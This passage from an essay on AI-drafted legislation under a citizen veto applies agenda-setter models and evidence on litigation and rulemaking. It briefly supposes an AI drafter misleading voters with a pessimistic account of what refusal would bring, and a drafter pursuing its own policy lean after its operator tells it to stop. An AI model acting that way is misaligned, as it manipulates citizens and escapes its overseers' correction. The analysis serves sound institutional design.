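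The veto limits the drafter, which would otherwise have imposed 90. But it protects people well only when the status quo suits them. In Romer and Rosenthal's example, a highway department asks voters to pay for a new bridge, and the worse the old bridge is, the more expensive a replacement they will approve. Under ordinary cost-benefit analysis, the size of bridge worth building would not depend on the state of the old one.

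The measure that passes becomes the next reversion point. Once bus funding is at 80, the drafter has no reason to propose 50, and citizens can't get there by refusing proposals. Requiring a second body's consent would narrow the range of measures that can pass, but it wouldn't lead the drafter to propose 50 either.

### What it costs to say no

To refuse a proposal, somebody usually has to collect signatures and run a campaign, and the city has to hold a vote. Suppose the median voter finds this as bad as having policy move 5 points further from her ideal. At q = 40 she is 10 points below her ideal, and refusing would leave her as badly off as being 15 points away. So she now accepts 65, which leaves her worse off than if the drafter had proposed nothing.

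Even a small burden on refusing can let the drafter move policy a long way over several measures. At q = 50, where the veto used to protect her completely, the drafter can now get 55. That becomes the reversion point, so the drafter can get 60 next time, and eight such measures take the city from 50 to 90. Voters who foresaw this might refuse the first measure, but the operator could resubmit it every year, and they would lose 5 points each time they refused.

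Romer and Rosenthal assume that the law fixes the reversion point. An operator with more freedom could lower it by putting an expiry date on every measure, so that refusing the next version would leave people with nothing. They had a similar worry about zero-base budgeting, a 1970s plan for Congress to review federal programmes from zero at least every five years. The plan was meant to eliminate waste, but if Congress was unwilling to lose a programme, the threat of a zero budget might help the agency get more money. Romer and Rosenthal also conclude that most voters can be better off when officials may levy some tax without voter approval, because this raises the reversion point.

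The drafter's power also depends on what voters think will happen if they refuse. Suppose their ideal policy is 50 and the true reversion point is 40. If they think it is 20, they will accept 80 and end up 30 points from their ideal instead of 10. An AI drafter that writes the official explanation of what happens after a "no" vote could therefore gain a lot from a pessimistic estimate. Somebody independent of the operator should write that explanation.

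### Oregon's school budgets

Romer and Rosenthal tested the model on Oregon school districts. A district could levy a certain amount without a vote but needed voters' approval for anything more. That amount depended on the district's spending in 1916, so by the 1970s it varied widely between districts, and in many it was zero. If voters kept refusing, the schools could close, and in some districts they did for several months.

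In *If at First You Don't Succeed*, Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal (1982) studied the 1971–72 budgets of 111 school districts and estimated that schools needed about $211 per pupil to stay open. Where voters thought rejecting the budget would leave schools with slightly less than that, officials proposed budgets 14.3% higher than where voters thought it would leave them with slightly more. The estimate is imprecise (the standard error implies a range of roughly 4% to 25%), but its direction matches the model's prediction.

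Voters also acted as if state grants, which averaged $229 per pupil, did not exist. Each grant dollar therefore added a dollar to spending without lowering local taxes, and the grants raised proposed budgets by about 30%. Had voters known about the grants, nearly every district would have been above the $211 threshold, so much of the threat worked only because voters misjudged what refusal would do.

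Districts with little money in 1916 may have differed from the others in ways the study could not measure. A later change in the law is a better test because it altered the reversion point in the same districts. From 1987 to 1990, a "safety net" guaranteed each district at least the previous year's spending in dollars if voters refused its proposal. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal, in *The twilight of the setter*, found that this sharply limited officials' ability to win approval for large budgets by threatening voters with a low reversion.

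District size also seems to matter. According to *Political Markets, Property Tax Referenda, and Local School Spending*, large Oregon districts between 1981 and 1986 used low reversion budgets to get more spending than voters wanted. Romer, Rosenthal and Munley (1987), in *Economic Incentives and Political Institutions*, found a similar difference among 544 New York districts, where large ones behaved more like budget-maximisers and small ones stayed closer to what the median voter wanted. The pattern may extend to a national AI drafter, which would work on a far larger scale, but that is a guess.

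### Predicting the voters

Oregon's officials could not forecast votes exactly, and they seem to have learned little from losing. Of the 42 districts that lost their first vote in 1971, 16 proposed the same sum again and three asked for slightly more. Only ten cut their proposal by more than 2%. Ladha and colleagues suspect that officials expected more parents to vote once schools looked likely to close.

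An AI drafter could study polls, consultation responses and past votes before each proposal. It would only have to predict what a majority would accept, not what each individual would. To see how much this helps, let q = 20 and s = 90, and suppose that m is equally likely to be 40 or 60.

A drafter that doesn't know whether m is 40 or 60 can propose 60, which passes either way and leaves funding 30 points from its goal. If it proposes 90 instead, voters accept when m is 60, but when m is 40 they refuse and funding stays at 20, 70 points from the goal. That averages 35 points from the goal, so the drafter proposes 60. If it knows m, it proposes 60 when m is 40 and 90 when m is 60.

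| | Voters' loss if m = 40 | Voters' loss if m = 60 | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No proposal: funding stays at 20 | 20 | 40 | 30 |
| Drafter is unsure and proposes 60 | 20 | 0 | 10 |
| Drafter knows m and proposes 60 or 90 | 20 | 30 | 25 |

Better prediction leaves voters 15 points worse off on average, because a drafter that is unsure of m has to be cautious. But it doesn't always hurt them. If the drafter thought m was more than 57% likely to be 60, it would risk proposing 90 anyway. Knowing m would then spare it some defeats without making voters worse off.

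Consultation can give the drafter this knowledge. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) studies bargaining in which the person with the veto can first disclose something about her preferences. It uses Romer and Rosenthal's acceptance rule, under which she accepts anything up to twice her ideal if the status quo is 0. In the bus example, an electorate that wants 60 gets 60 if the drafter thinks it might want 40, but gets 90 if it answers the consultation honestly. When the drafter's aims differ from theirs, people therefore have a reason to hide how much of a policy they want, even though the consultation also exists to find out what they need.

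If the operator can propose again after a defeat, it can learn from the refusal, but voters can also refuse an acceptable proposal in the hope of a better one. *Sequential Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (Ali, Kartik and Kleiner, 2022) shows that repeated proposals can favour either side when both are patient. In one kind of equilibrium, the proposer keeps making concessions until voters get roughly what they want, unless their views are extreme. In another, the proposer asks for little at first and more later.

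To put their example on the bus scale, let the status quo be 0 and the proposer's goal 100, with voters wanting either 40 or 60. An offer of 80 would pass in both cases. But the proposer can open with about 20 instead, which voters who want 40 accept. Voters who want 60 refuse, because they expect an offer of 100 next and both offers are about 40 points from their ideal. The proposer learns from the refusal that they want 60, so it has no reason to offer less than 100 afterward, and they accept because the alternative is 0. Opening with 20 is better for the proposer than a safe 80 if it thinks voters are more than 75% likely to want 60.

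Which equilibrium occurs depends partly on what each side expects of the other. Human proposers often find it hard to stick to a threat once it has failed. An operator might stick to one better by publishing an instruction that forbids the drafter to compromise, if voters believed the instruction would stay in place.

### Bundles and the order of votes

The drafter can also choose what goes into a measure. Suppose the median voter values free bus travel for teenagers at +10 points and a clause that makes parking fines harder to appeal at −8. The clause would fail by itself, but she accepts a measure that contains both because it leaves her 2 points better off than the status quo.

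Limiting each measure to one subject would stop the drafter from bundling plainly unrelated proposals, although somebody would have to decide what counts as one subject. Letting citizens veto single clauses would prevent more bundling, but it would also let them split proposals that belong together, such as a hospital and the tax that pays for it.

With several votes in a row, the order can matter more than the content of any one measure. Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2022), in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity*, give an example with four policies, which could be four uses for a disused railway yard. The yard is now a park. The operator would most like offices there, then a car park, then housing, and likes the park least. Three voters rank the options as follows:

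| Voter | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Park | Offices | Car park | Housing |
| B | Car park | Housing | Park | Offices |
| C | Housing | Park | Offices | Car park |

The operator first proposes housing, and B and C vote to replace the park. It then proposes a car park, which A and B prefer to housing. Finally it proposes offices, which A and C prefer to a car park. The city now has offices, although all three voters preferred the park to offices.

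Even voters with foresight accept the housing, because refusing it would leave the park as the default with two votes left, and the operator can use those to get a car park. Accepting it leads to offices, which A and C prefer to a car park, so they vote for housing in the first round. All three would do better by promising to keep the park, but B and C would want to break the promise in the last vote, when they could have housing instead.

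An agenda-setter that can adapt each proposal to the last vote, and that has enough rounds, always gets its favourite policy if the problem is what Ali, Bernheim and colleagues call manipulable. A problem is manipulable if, for every current policy except the agenda-setter's favourite, there is another that both the agenda-setter and a majority prefer. Funding one bus service usually doesn't meet this condition, because the options vary along a single dimension. Problems with three or more dimensions almost always do, so an agenda-setter can gain from bundling a simple question with others, even settled ones. If the agenda-setter can add local spending or cash transfers, any problem becomes manipulable under majority rule, and three rounds are enough.

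The result requires a deadline. If anyone can reopen the question indefinitely, the agenda-setter has much less power, because no vote is final. An annual budget has a natural deadline, and an operator could invent others. The theorem also assumes that the agenda-setter knows everyone's preferences and that voters reason perfectly about later rounds, which real electorates don't do. Still, *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978) reports that controlling the agenda alone appeared to be enough to control a real group's decision, within limits its research had not yet mapped.

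### Letting citizens change the text

A right to put forward a rival proposal would change the result of the bus example, because the drafter would have to beat the rival as well as the status quo. With m = 50 and q = 20, suppose a residents' group puts 35 on the ballot. The median voter prefers 35 to 20, so the rival works like a better reversion point, and the drafter can now get no more than 65, down from 80.

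A rival can do more if it has the final chance to amend the proposal. Suppose a taxpayers' group that wants 10 can amend the drafter's proposal before the vote. If the drafter proposes 80, the group can change it to just over 20, which the median voter, who wants 50, likes slightly better. If the drafter proposes 60, the group can change it to just over 40. The further the drafter goes above 50, the further the group can go below it, so the drafter does best by proposing 50.

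The amendment right works because the group holding it wants something different from the drafter. If only bus companies held it, and they wanted 90 like the drafter, the result would stay at 80. Writing a rival measure also takes resources, and Romer and Rosenthal note that agenda control persists even with popular initiatives when the resources needed are large.

The outcome also depends on which side can respond to the other's proposal. Suppose the median voter wants 50. If residents launch an initiative for 30 and the operator may then add a counter-proposal, it can offer just under 70 and win. If the initiative were for 45, the operator could offer only just under 55. Residents therefore do best to propose what the median voter wants, even if they would prefer something else.

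Amendments help less when a measure covers many subjects. The theorem in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* extends to open-rule bargaining, which allows amendments, as long as a single agenda-setter keeps real-time control of the proposals. So citizens' amendments need a place on the ballot that the operator can't take away.

### When it pays to accept a ban on amendments

Gilligan and Krehbiel (1987), in *Collective Decision-Making and Standing Committees*, argue that people can benefit from giving up the right to amend. They ask why the US House of Representatives, in the late nineteenth century, made growing use of procedures that barred amendments to committee bills, when a majority could have rejected these limits on its own influence.

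In their model, nobody knows at first exactly what a policy will do. A committee can commission a study to find out, but the rest of the legislature can't see the findings. Suppose a committee that likes large projects finds that a river needs a three-metre flood wall, and proposes four metres. If the other members can amend the bill, they will suspect padding and cut the height without knowing by how much. The committee expects this, so it has little reason to reveal what it found, and may not commission the study. If the other members can only accept or refuse the bill, the committee's work has more influence on the result. The committee then has more reason to do the study, and the other members can learn more about the river from its proposal. The legislature may get a somewhat higher wall than it wanted, but it doesn't have to guess how high to build it.

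The arrangement benefits the legislature only if its preferences are not too far from the committee's and expertise isn't too hard to acquire. Two studies give the theory some support. *The Informational Theory of Legislative Committees* (2018) tested a related model in the laboratory and found that committee members gave useful information and improved decisions even when their interests differed from the legislature's. *Testing an Informational Theory of Legislation* (2012) used House roll-call votes and found that the more biased a bill's sponsor was, the less likely the House was to ban amendments to it.

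This argument is a good reason not to assume that more amendment is always better, particularly for technical measures that a popular amendment could ruin. But it is weaker for an AI drafter. A committee needs some reward for months of study, whereas an AI drafter will do the analysis if its operator pays for it. The law could also require the operator to publish the data and calculations, though this helps only if somebody else can check them. And the House can decide for each bill whether to give up amendments, whereas citizens in the model regime would have to accept or refuse every bill as written, even when the drafter's goal was far from theirs.

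### Whose goal is s?

Romer and Rosenthal assumed that officials want the largest budget they can get. Their motives need not be selfish, since a school superintendent may sincerely believe that the schools deserve more money. An AI drafter fits the model even if it has no beliefs or wishes, as long as its proposals consistently lean in the same direction within the range voters will accept.

The goal is the operator's if the operator chose it and the proposals change when the operator changes it. If a transport minister tells the drafter to favour road-building, s is the minister's goal. The drafter has its own goal, in the model's sense, if its proposals lean in a direction the operator didn't choose and continue to do so after the operator tells it to stop. For example, a system trained mostly on existing statutes might keep proposing criminal offences where a subsidy would work better.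 Many cases would fall in between. An operator may ask for "economic growth" and never notice that the drafter consistently picks the version of growth that favours large cities.

If a review body reran the drafter with different instructions and the proposals barely changed, replacing the minister would not help much, and somebody would have to retrain or replace the drafter.

The operator could also tell the drafter to aim for m. In the bus example, the drafter would then propose 50, and its ability to predict what voters want would help them. Majority preference isn't the same as public reasons, so minorities such as the tenants in the flooded basements would still need other protection. Citizens would also depend on the operator not to change the instruction. With q at 20, an operator who changed the goal from 50 to 90 could move the next proposal from 50 to 80, and it would still pass.

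## What does a citizen veto cost or save in policy quality?

Even if the operator tells the drafter to aim for what citizens want, the drafter will still publish some bad measures, and citizens will still veto some good ones. Whether the veto improves policy depends on how often each mistake happens and how much harm it does. Most of the evidence comes from lawsuits against roads, power plants and housing, the closest thing to a citizen veto whose costs researchers have measured in detail.

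### Why extra vetoes make policy harder to change

In *Decision Making in Political Systems*, Tsebelis (1995) compares political systems by their capacity to change policy. He counts veto players, the people or bodies that must agree before the status quo can change. They can be institutions, such as the two chambers of the US Congress, or parties in a coalition government.

In the bus example, suppose funding is now at 40 and each veto player accepts any level at least as close to its own ideal as 40 is. The table adds veto players one at a time.

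| Veto player added | Its ideal | What it accepts | What all players so far accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | 70 | 40 to 100 | 40 to 100 |
| Voters, through the popular veto | 55 | 40 to 70 | 40 to 70 |
| Finance board | 60 | 40 to 80 | 40 to 70 |
| Citizen panel | 45 | 40 to 50 | 40 to 50 |
| Taxpayers' council | 30 | 20 to 40 | 40 only |

A new veto player can only shrink the set of acceptable changes or leave it as it was. The finance board leaves it unchanged because it accepts everything that the operator and the voters both accept. The taxpayers' council blocks every change because it wants less spending and everyone else wants more. Tsebelis argues in *Veto Players* (2002) that policy becomes more stable as the players' views move further apart and as their number grows.

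Keeping a policy unchanged protects people only if the policy suits them, but stability can also be useful in itself. A family is more likely to rely on a 15-year subsidy when buying a heat pump if several bodies would have to agree to cancel it. *Veto Players and Policy Trade-Offs* describes the usual view that countries with many veto players can commit to a policy but struggle to adapt it, though the paper questions whether commitment and adaptability must conflict.

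Researchers have mainly tested the theory on coalition governments. In 1999 Tsebelis examined laws on working time and working conditions in 15 West European countries between 1981 and 1991, and found that governments whose parties disagreed more passed fewer significant laws. Mark Hallerberg and Scott Basinger had found in 1998 that rich countries with more veto players cut their top tax rates less in the late 1980s. These results support the prediction that veto players limit change, but they don't show whether the missing laws and tax cuts would have done any good. Voters with a veto also ignore most bills, while a party leader in a coalition follows every one, so the popular veto may block less than the theory implies.

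### Refusing a reform that most people would keep

*Resistance to Reform* (Fernandez and Rodrik, 1991) shows that voters can reject a reform that would benefit most of them, even if they all understand its overall effects. This can happen when some people don't know whether they will benefit.

Suppose 100 voters are voting on a plan to redraw the bus routes. Forty of them live along the new main line and know they will each gain 1 point. Of the other 60, 20 will gain 1 point and 40 will lose 1 point, depending on where the smaller stops go. None of the 60 knows which group they are in, so each expects to lose a third of a point on average. All 60 vote no and the plan fails by 60 to 40, although it would have benefited 60 of the 100 voters.

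If the city had introduced the plan without a vote, a later attempt to repeal it would have failed by 60 to 40, because the 20 lucky ones would have known by then that they were better off. Uncertainty can also lead voters to adopt a bad plan. Suppose 40 people know they will lose, and the other 60 know that 40 of them will gain and 20 will lose, but not which. The 60 vote yes, and a majority ends up worse off. People can discover this mistake once the plan is in place and repeal it, but they never find out what a rejected plan would have done for them.

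The timing of a popular veto therefore matters. A vote held after a year's trial would keep the good plan and remove the bad one, but some people would lose out during the trial, and some projects, such as dams, can't be tried for a year. The drafter might also be able to tell each household in advance where its stop would be. The plan would then pass by 60 to 40 if people believed the forecast. Compensation could work too, since moving 0.7 points from each winner would give each loser 1.05 and leave everybody better off. But the winners are a majority and could vote to end the compensation, so people who expected this would still reject the plan.

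The example assumes that people vote only on what they expect for themselves. Voters who cared equally about everyone would approve the plan, because it produces a net gain of 20 points. Real voters are probably somewhere in between.

### A screening model

The value of a veto depends heavily on how many of the drafter's measures are bad. Suppose an operator publishes 100 measures, of which 90 bring a gain of 1 each and 10 cause a loss of 5 each. Without a veto, the total is 90 − 50 = 40. If citizens and review bodies strike down 80% of the bad measures but also, by mistake, 10% of the good ones, 81 good measures and two bad ones remain, for a total of 81 − 10 = 71.

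If the drafter improves until only two measures in 100 are bad, the same editors do slight harm:

| | 10 bad measures in 100 | 2 bad measures in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Total without editing | 40 | 88 |
| Bad measures struck down | 8 | 1.6 |
| Good measures struck down | 9 | 9.8 |
| Total with editing | 71 | 86.2 |

Let *p* be the share of measures that are bad. For each measure published, editing prevents an average loss of 0.8 × 5 × *p* and causes an average loss of 0.1 × 1 × (1 − *p*). The two are equal when *p* is about 2.4%, so editing improves policy above that share and worsens it below.

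The result depends heavily on how much damage a bad measure does. If each one does 100 units of damage instead of 5, editing is worthwhile as long as more than about one in 800 measures (0.12%) is bad. An operator would struggle to show that its drafter was safer than that. Even with no disasters, it would take a record of about 2,400 comparable measures to be 95% confident that the true rate was below one in 800.

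Citizen editors who almost never see a bad measure may stop reading closely. If they caught only 20% of the bad measures and still struck down 10% of the good ones, the break-even share at a loss of 5 would rise from 2.4% to about 9%. A better drafter could therefore weaken the case for editing both by making fewer mistakes and by making citizens worse at spotting them.

The model leaves out several effects. Challenges delay measures that eventually survive. The threat of a challenge may lead an operator to fix bad drafts before publishing them, or to abandon good ones that seem likely to be challenged. An operator can also reissue a good measure after it is vetoed. The next table adds each effect separately to the case with 10 bad measures, using invented numbers.

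| Addition to the model | Total with editing |
|---|---|
| None | 71 |
| Failed challenges delay 30 of the surviving good measures, at a cost of 0.2 each | 65 |
| The operator turns 5 of the bad measures into good ones before publishing | 80.5 |
| The operator drops 10 of the good measures before publishing | 62 |
| The operator reissues the 9 good measures that fell, each having lost a tenth of its value | 79.1 |

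A count of successful challenges would leave out drafts that an operator repaired or abandoned because it expected a veto. If the veto deterred every bad measure, any measures citizens struck down would be good ones, and the veto would appear only to do harm.

### What lawsuits cost infrastructure

In England, a minister decides whether large projects such as motorways and power stations may go ahead, and opponents can then ask a court to review the decision. The Ministry of Justice's *Judicial Review and Nationally Significant Infrastructure Projects* (2024) counts 137 such decisions between 2008 and May 2024. Opponents challenged 34 of them in court, and only four challenges succeeded. National Highways, which builds England's main roads, calculated that legal challenges added between £66 million and £121 million to the cost of each affected scheme.

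If those figures are right, each successful challenge would have to save roughly £500 million to £900 million to pay for the seven or eight unsuccessful ones. This estimate is rough because the figures come from an agency that opponents sue, and they cover roads, whereas many of the other projects were power stations or waste plants. The calculation also omits any savings from bad projects that the threat of a lawsuit deterred.

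A two-year case can delay construction by more than two years, because builders may miss the season for a wildlife survey and have to wait for the next, or lose their place in a supplier's queue. According to the Ministry of Justice's *Judicial Review Reforms Beyond Nationally Significant Infrastructure* (2026), a claim takes about 16 months on average. Since February 2026, claims against these projects have gone straight to an oral hearing, and claimants can't appeal if the judge finds their case totally without merit. The government expects its full set of reforms to save up to six months of court time in cases that go through a full hearing and appeal.

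Faster screening could also let more bad decisions through. Under the old system, the Court of Appeal reversed about half of the refusals made at oral hearings, so a single judge's first view was often unreliable. The new rule reduces this risk by keeping the appeal for claims that are weak but not hopeless. Some respondents to the government's consultation doubted that there was a systemic problem, and many thought that changes elsewhere in the planning process would save more time.

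### Time in court and actual delay

The United States has far more cases to study. The National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to examine the environmental effects of major projects, and opponents can sue if they think an agency did this badly. *NEPA Litigation Over Large Energy and Transport Infrastructure Projects* (Bennon and Wilson, 2023) covers 355 projects that completed a full environmental review between 2010 and 2018. Opponents challenged 28% of them in court, including nearly two-thirds of the solar projects.

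*The Procedural Hangover* covers more than 1,400 cases and comes from the Breakthrough Institute, a think tank that favours loosening the law. The median project spent one year and seven months in legal proceedings, and 7% spent more than six years. Courts found a legal flaw and ordered the agency to correct it in 26% of rulings. *Will NEPA Reform Actually Work This Time?* (2026) cites a much longer average delay of 4.2 years from an earlier Breakthrough study. That study covered only cases that reached an appeals court, which take longer than most, and an average gives more weight to the slowest cases than a median does.

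Developers can often keep building while a case continues, so time in court doesn't necessarily delay a project. Resources for the Future's *Taking Green Energy Projects to Court* examined 32 solar and 16 wind projects that had full reviews. Opponents sued over 12 of the solar projects and eight of the wind projects, and mostly lost. Four of the 12 solar projects were already operating when the appeals courts ruled. Across all the renewable projects it studied, litigation helped end three and significantly delayed six more, but projects that faced lawsuits took about as long to develop as those that didn't.

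This comparison doesn't show that the lawsuits were harmless, because many of the solar projects that faced lawsuits had gone through an accelerated review and might otherwise have finished sooner than the rest. Bennon and Wilson also suggest that private developers may accept a greater risk of litigation in return for a faster review. If so, the time spent on a lawsuit partly replaces time the developer would have spent negotiating with opponents beforehand.

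It can also be hard to tell whether a successful challenge improved anything. In 2012 the US Forest Service approved the Smokey Project, which would have thinned and deliberately burned parts of a Californian forest to reduce the risk of wildfire. An environmental group sued, and in 2017 a court found that the agency had not properly considered the effect on the northern spotted owl. The agency corrected its analysis and won the final appeal in 2019. The following year, before much work could start, California's largest recorded wildfire burned the whole site. The Breakthrough Institute presents this as a case of obstruction, but concedes that nobody can know how much the thinning would have helped. The project may still have been worth doing despite the real fault in the agency's original analysis.

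A failed court challenge doesn't prove that the project was good, since judges consider only whether the agency followed the law. In 2025 the US Supreme Court told lower courts to defer more to agencies in these cases. Agencies won 12 of that year's appeals over full reviews outright and two in part, according to NAEP, a professional association for environmental specialists. Making challenges harder to win would lower their success rate even if project quality stayed the same.

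### Defensive drafting

Some of the cost arises before anyone sues. Bennon and Wilson describe a 2010 survey in which Forest Service officials said they often ranked the likelihood of litigation above the likely environmental effects when deciding whether a project needed a full environmental review. The US Department of Energy reported that between 2003 and 2012 its full reviews took an average of 33 months and cost $5.8 million. An AI drafter could probably write the review document far more cheaply, but fieldwork and consultation would still take time. If its operator mainly wanted to withstand a lawsuit, the drafter might just produce a longer defence of the same project.

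Citizens' influence can change what governments build, as well as how they document it. Bennon and Wilson summarise work by Leah Brooks and Zachary Liscow on American freeways between 1956 and 1993. Spending per mile more than tripled after adjusting for inflation, although the prices of labour and materials barely changed. Most of the increase tracked local incomes and house prices, which Brooks and Liscow treat as signs of "citizen voice". The link with income appeared only after 1970. Freeways also became more winding and used more structures such as bridges. The study shows a correlation, and richer places may have wanted better roads. Some of the money bought things residents valued, such as a route that avoided their homes.

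### The price of permission in Los Angeles

The best estimate of what approval costs comes from housing. In Los Angeles, a landowner can get all the permits for a building and then sell the land with the permits attached. *How Costly Is Permitting in Housing Development?* (Soltas and Gruber, 2026) uses these sales to estimate what developers will pay to skip the permitting process.

Comparing approved plots with unapproved ones could mislead, because owners may seek permits for the plots that are already worth most. Soltas and Gruber therefore looked at plots advertised more than once, and compared the change in asking price when a plot gained permits with the change for plots that remained without them. Of the 95,724 plots in their data, 5,092 appeared both with and without permits. Approval raised the price of vacant land by 50%, and the average premium was $48 per square foot.

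They also found that developers who bought approved land were about 10 percentage points more likely to finish building within four years, from a baseline of 35%. This result is less certain because it compares similar projects on different plots. They estimate that permitting accounts for about a third of the gap between house prices and construction costs in Los Angeles.

These figures cover the whole approval process, including technical checks unrelated to citizens' objections. About three-quarters of developments with five or more homes undergo some review under California's environmental law, and opponents appeal about one in five of those reviews. So appeals directly affect roughly 15% of such developments, though the prospect of an appeal may slow others. The premium also covers only developers' costs. It doesn't count what neighbours gain when a review improves a building, or what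 people lose when they can't find a home because nobody built one.

### Losses that challenges prevented

In 1959 San Francisco's supervisors responded to protests by halting most of the city's planned freeways. Over the following decade, residents of other American cities also got routes moved or cancelled. In *Freeway Revolts! The Quality of Life Effects of Highways*, Brinkman and Lin (2024) found that among neighbourhoods that received freeways, central ones grew more slowly than outlying ones, because the damage to daily life there outweighed the benefit of faster travel. A freeway can, for example, cut people off from shops and friends on the other side. In a model fitted to Chicago, this loss of quality of life explained a third of freeways' effect on the central city's decline.

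Protesters who stopped a freeway through a central neighbourhood probably saved it from real harm. The study doesn't directly measure what the cancelled roads would have done, and some of the traffic must have gone elsewhere. If planners moved a route to a district whose residents protested less, the protests may only have shifted the harm there.

A challenge can also improve a project without stopping it. In 2010 the Quechan Tribe won a court order against a solar plant on federal land in California's Imperial Valley. The developers sold the project, and according to Resources for the Future, the new owner moved it to nearby farmland, which avoided the problems with the original site. Lawsuits against the federal land agency's solar and wind approvals then largely stopped. Opponents may have given up because they kept losing. The agency and developers may also have learned to consult tribes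 earlier and avoid sensitive land, in which case the early lawsuits improved later projects that nobody challenged.

Experts disagree about whether the American system as a whole is worth its cost. Bennon and Wilson think the environmental review law has probably benefited the environment, because agencies that must study the harm they might do tend to do less of it. Liscow (2025), in *Getting Infrastructure Built*, concludes that permitting is slow, infrastructure is expensive and environmental outcomes are not particularly good. Both could be right if the environment would have been even worse without the reviews, but nobody can observe that alternative. Bennon and Wilson argue that the full costs are just as hard to attribute to a single law.

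A government that used AI to draft many local measures could gather better evidence on the effects of vetoes. If some districts vetoed a measure and similar ones kept it, researchers could follow both groups and estimate how often the vetoes had prevented harm. Districts that veto a measure may still differ from those that accept it, so the most informative comparisons would be between districts that narrowly vetoed it and those that narrowly accepted it.

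## What do existing systems of expert-drafted law show?

Unelected experts already write a great deal of binding law. US federal agencies publish 3,000 to 4,000 final regulations in an average year, according to Nextgov's *Are citizens' voices heard in rulemaking?* (2013). The European Commission proposes almost all European Union legislation. Between 1988 and 2005, five rounds of commissions settled which American military bases would close. In each system somebody can reject what the experts write, but what else that person or body can do varies.

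| | US agency rules | European Union laws | US base closures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who proposes? | An agency, under powers Congress gave it | The Commission, with few exceptions | The Defense Secretary, whose list goes to an independent commission |
| Who can amend? | The agency itself, after comments and White House review | Parliament and the Council, which needs unanimity if the Commission objects | The commission, where the list departs from published criteria |
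| Who can refuse? | Courts, on legal grounds; Congress, normally with the president's signature | Parliament or the Council | The president or Congress, but only the whole list |
| What happens by default? | The final rule takes effect | No law, until Parliament and the Council both approve | Once the president accepts it, the list takes effect |

Agency rules and closure lists are closer to the model regime, because they take effect without a vote in any elected chamber.

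### Do comments change US rules?

An agency normally publishes a proposal, invites comments from anyone and then issues a final rule with a justification, in which it must answer the significant comments. But according to Nextgov, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that between 2003 and 2010 agencies issued 35% of major rules and 44% of other rules without first publishing a proposal. Major rules are those that could have an economic impact of $100 million or more a year.

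When agencies do consult, much of the text changes. Leahey's *Only One-Third of Proposed Regulatory Obligations Survive to the Final Rule* compared 954 proposed rules with their final versions. Only 32% of the individual obligations, such as a duty to inspect equipment, survived in recognisable form, and the final rules contained about 6,700 obligations that were not in the proposals. *DOCKET*, by Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026), put survival at 57% in a much larger set of rules from 2016 to 2026. The gap probably comes from how each study matched texts. Leahey looked for similar sentence structure, so a thoroughly reworded obligation counted as gone, whereas Spangher and colleagues had a language model judge the matches. In both studies, agencies dropped provisions more than five times as often as they modified them.

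It is harder to tell how much of this the commenters caused. *Who Gets Heeded?* (Fan and Yao, 2026) studied rules from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and found that the agency revised 69% of the obligations that five or more commenters had addressed, against 51.5% of the rest. But some rulemakings may attract both more comments and more revision, and when obligations were compared within the same rulemaking, the difference was too uncertain to rely on. Most revisions were to obligations that nobody had commented on. An agency may make such changes in response to the White House or its own lawyers, so the amount of change is a poor measure of citizens' control.

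Spangher and colleagues therefore also looked for the commenters' own wording. Among comments matched to a provision the agency modified, 11% had their wording in the final text, and the agency took up the substance of another 12% in its own words. For provisions the agency added, the figures were 26% and 32%. Language models did this coding too, and human checkers confirmed 80% of a sample of the direct borrowings. These figures cover only comments on provisions that changed, so the share of all comments that had any effect must be much lower.

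People who get an answer from an agency may not have influenced its rule. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) describes how a researcher named Love analyzed 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. About two-thirds of the times that agencies cited comments, they made no change to the binding text. Love argues that agencies cite comments to build a record that will stand up in court while keeping the policy they wanted.

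Agencies describe the process more favourably. In GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2020), almost all of 52 agency offices said that comments had led to at least some substantive changes. Officials have an obvious reason to say so. But both findings can be true, because a rule with hundreds of comments counts as changed even if only one or two substantive changes were made.

Whether a comment changes a rule depends largely on what it asks for. In *When Will They Listen?*, Shapiro found that requests for clearer wording led to changes more than half the time, and requests for a different policy much less often. Businesses also tend to have more influence than other commenters. The number of comments seems to matter very little. In *Are Agencies Responsive to Mass Comment Campaigns?*, Prasad reports that about 1,000 campaigns of identical or nearly identical letters against 21 proposed EPA rules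 produced no substantive changes. Pettit might not object to this, because he wants challenges to succeed by argument. But the agency can ignore these campaigns even though they are the closest thing in rulemaking to a popular veto.

### How often courts strike rules down

People who lose at the comment stage can sue, for example by arguing that the rule is arbitrary and capricious. *Analyzing Major Rules in the Courts*, by Dimenstein, Goodson and Szeto, covers all 1,870 major rules issued from 1996 to the end of the first Trump administration. Opponents challenged 397 of them. Courts ruled on 320 and upheld 49% of those in full. They found fault with the rest, roughly 160 rules, or about one major rule in eleven.

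Opponents challenged 76% of the EPA's major rules in court but only 18% of the health department's. Rules from the Clinton administration survived intact in 63% of cases, compared with 31% for the first Trump administration. A court that rules against an agency may still leave the rule in force while the agency repairs it. Counting such mixed rulings as wins raises the EPA's success rate from 36% to 62%.

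Litigation can also do little to change how an agency acts afterwards. Wagner's *Revisiting the Impact of Judicial Review on Agency Rulemakings* found that courts reviewed only 8% of the EPA's 90 rules on toxic air pollution, and that the agency often ignored the rulings or limited their effect. Australia's welfare department responded in much the same way to tribunal decisions on Robodebt.

Under Chevron deference, US courts had to accept any reasonable agency interpretation of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended that doctrine in 2024 in *Loper Bright*, telling judges to find the best reading themselves. *Loper in Practice in the Lower Courts* (Goodwin and Holm, 2026) examined 91 decisions from the following 14 months. Courts upheld the agency's interpretation in 57% of them, compared with more than 70% in earlier studies of Chevron cases. They did so in 16 of the 18 cases in which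 they decided that Congress had meant to leave the agency some discretion, but in only four of the 19 in which they found the statute unambiguous. If that pattern holds, a legislature can restrain its experts considerably by giving them precise instructions.

*Loper Bright* may not have caused the fall to 57%, since the mix of cases may have changed. Goodwin and Holm's employer, the Center for Progressive Reform, generally favours regulation. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation, an advocacy group on the other side, responded with *De Novo Review Is Working* (2026), which treats the same figure as a sign of success. But a Justice Department lawyer quoted in Thomson Reuters' *Loper Bright Has Not Yet Led to an Anti-Reg Tsunami* called agencies' win rates "pretty consistent" so far.

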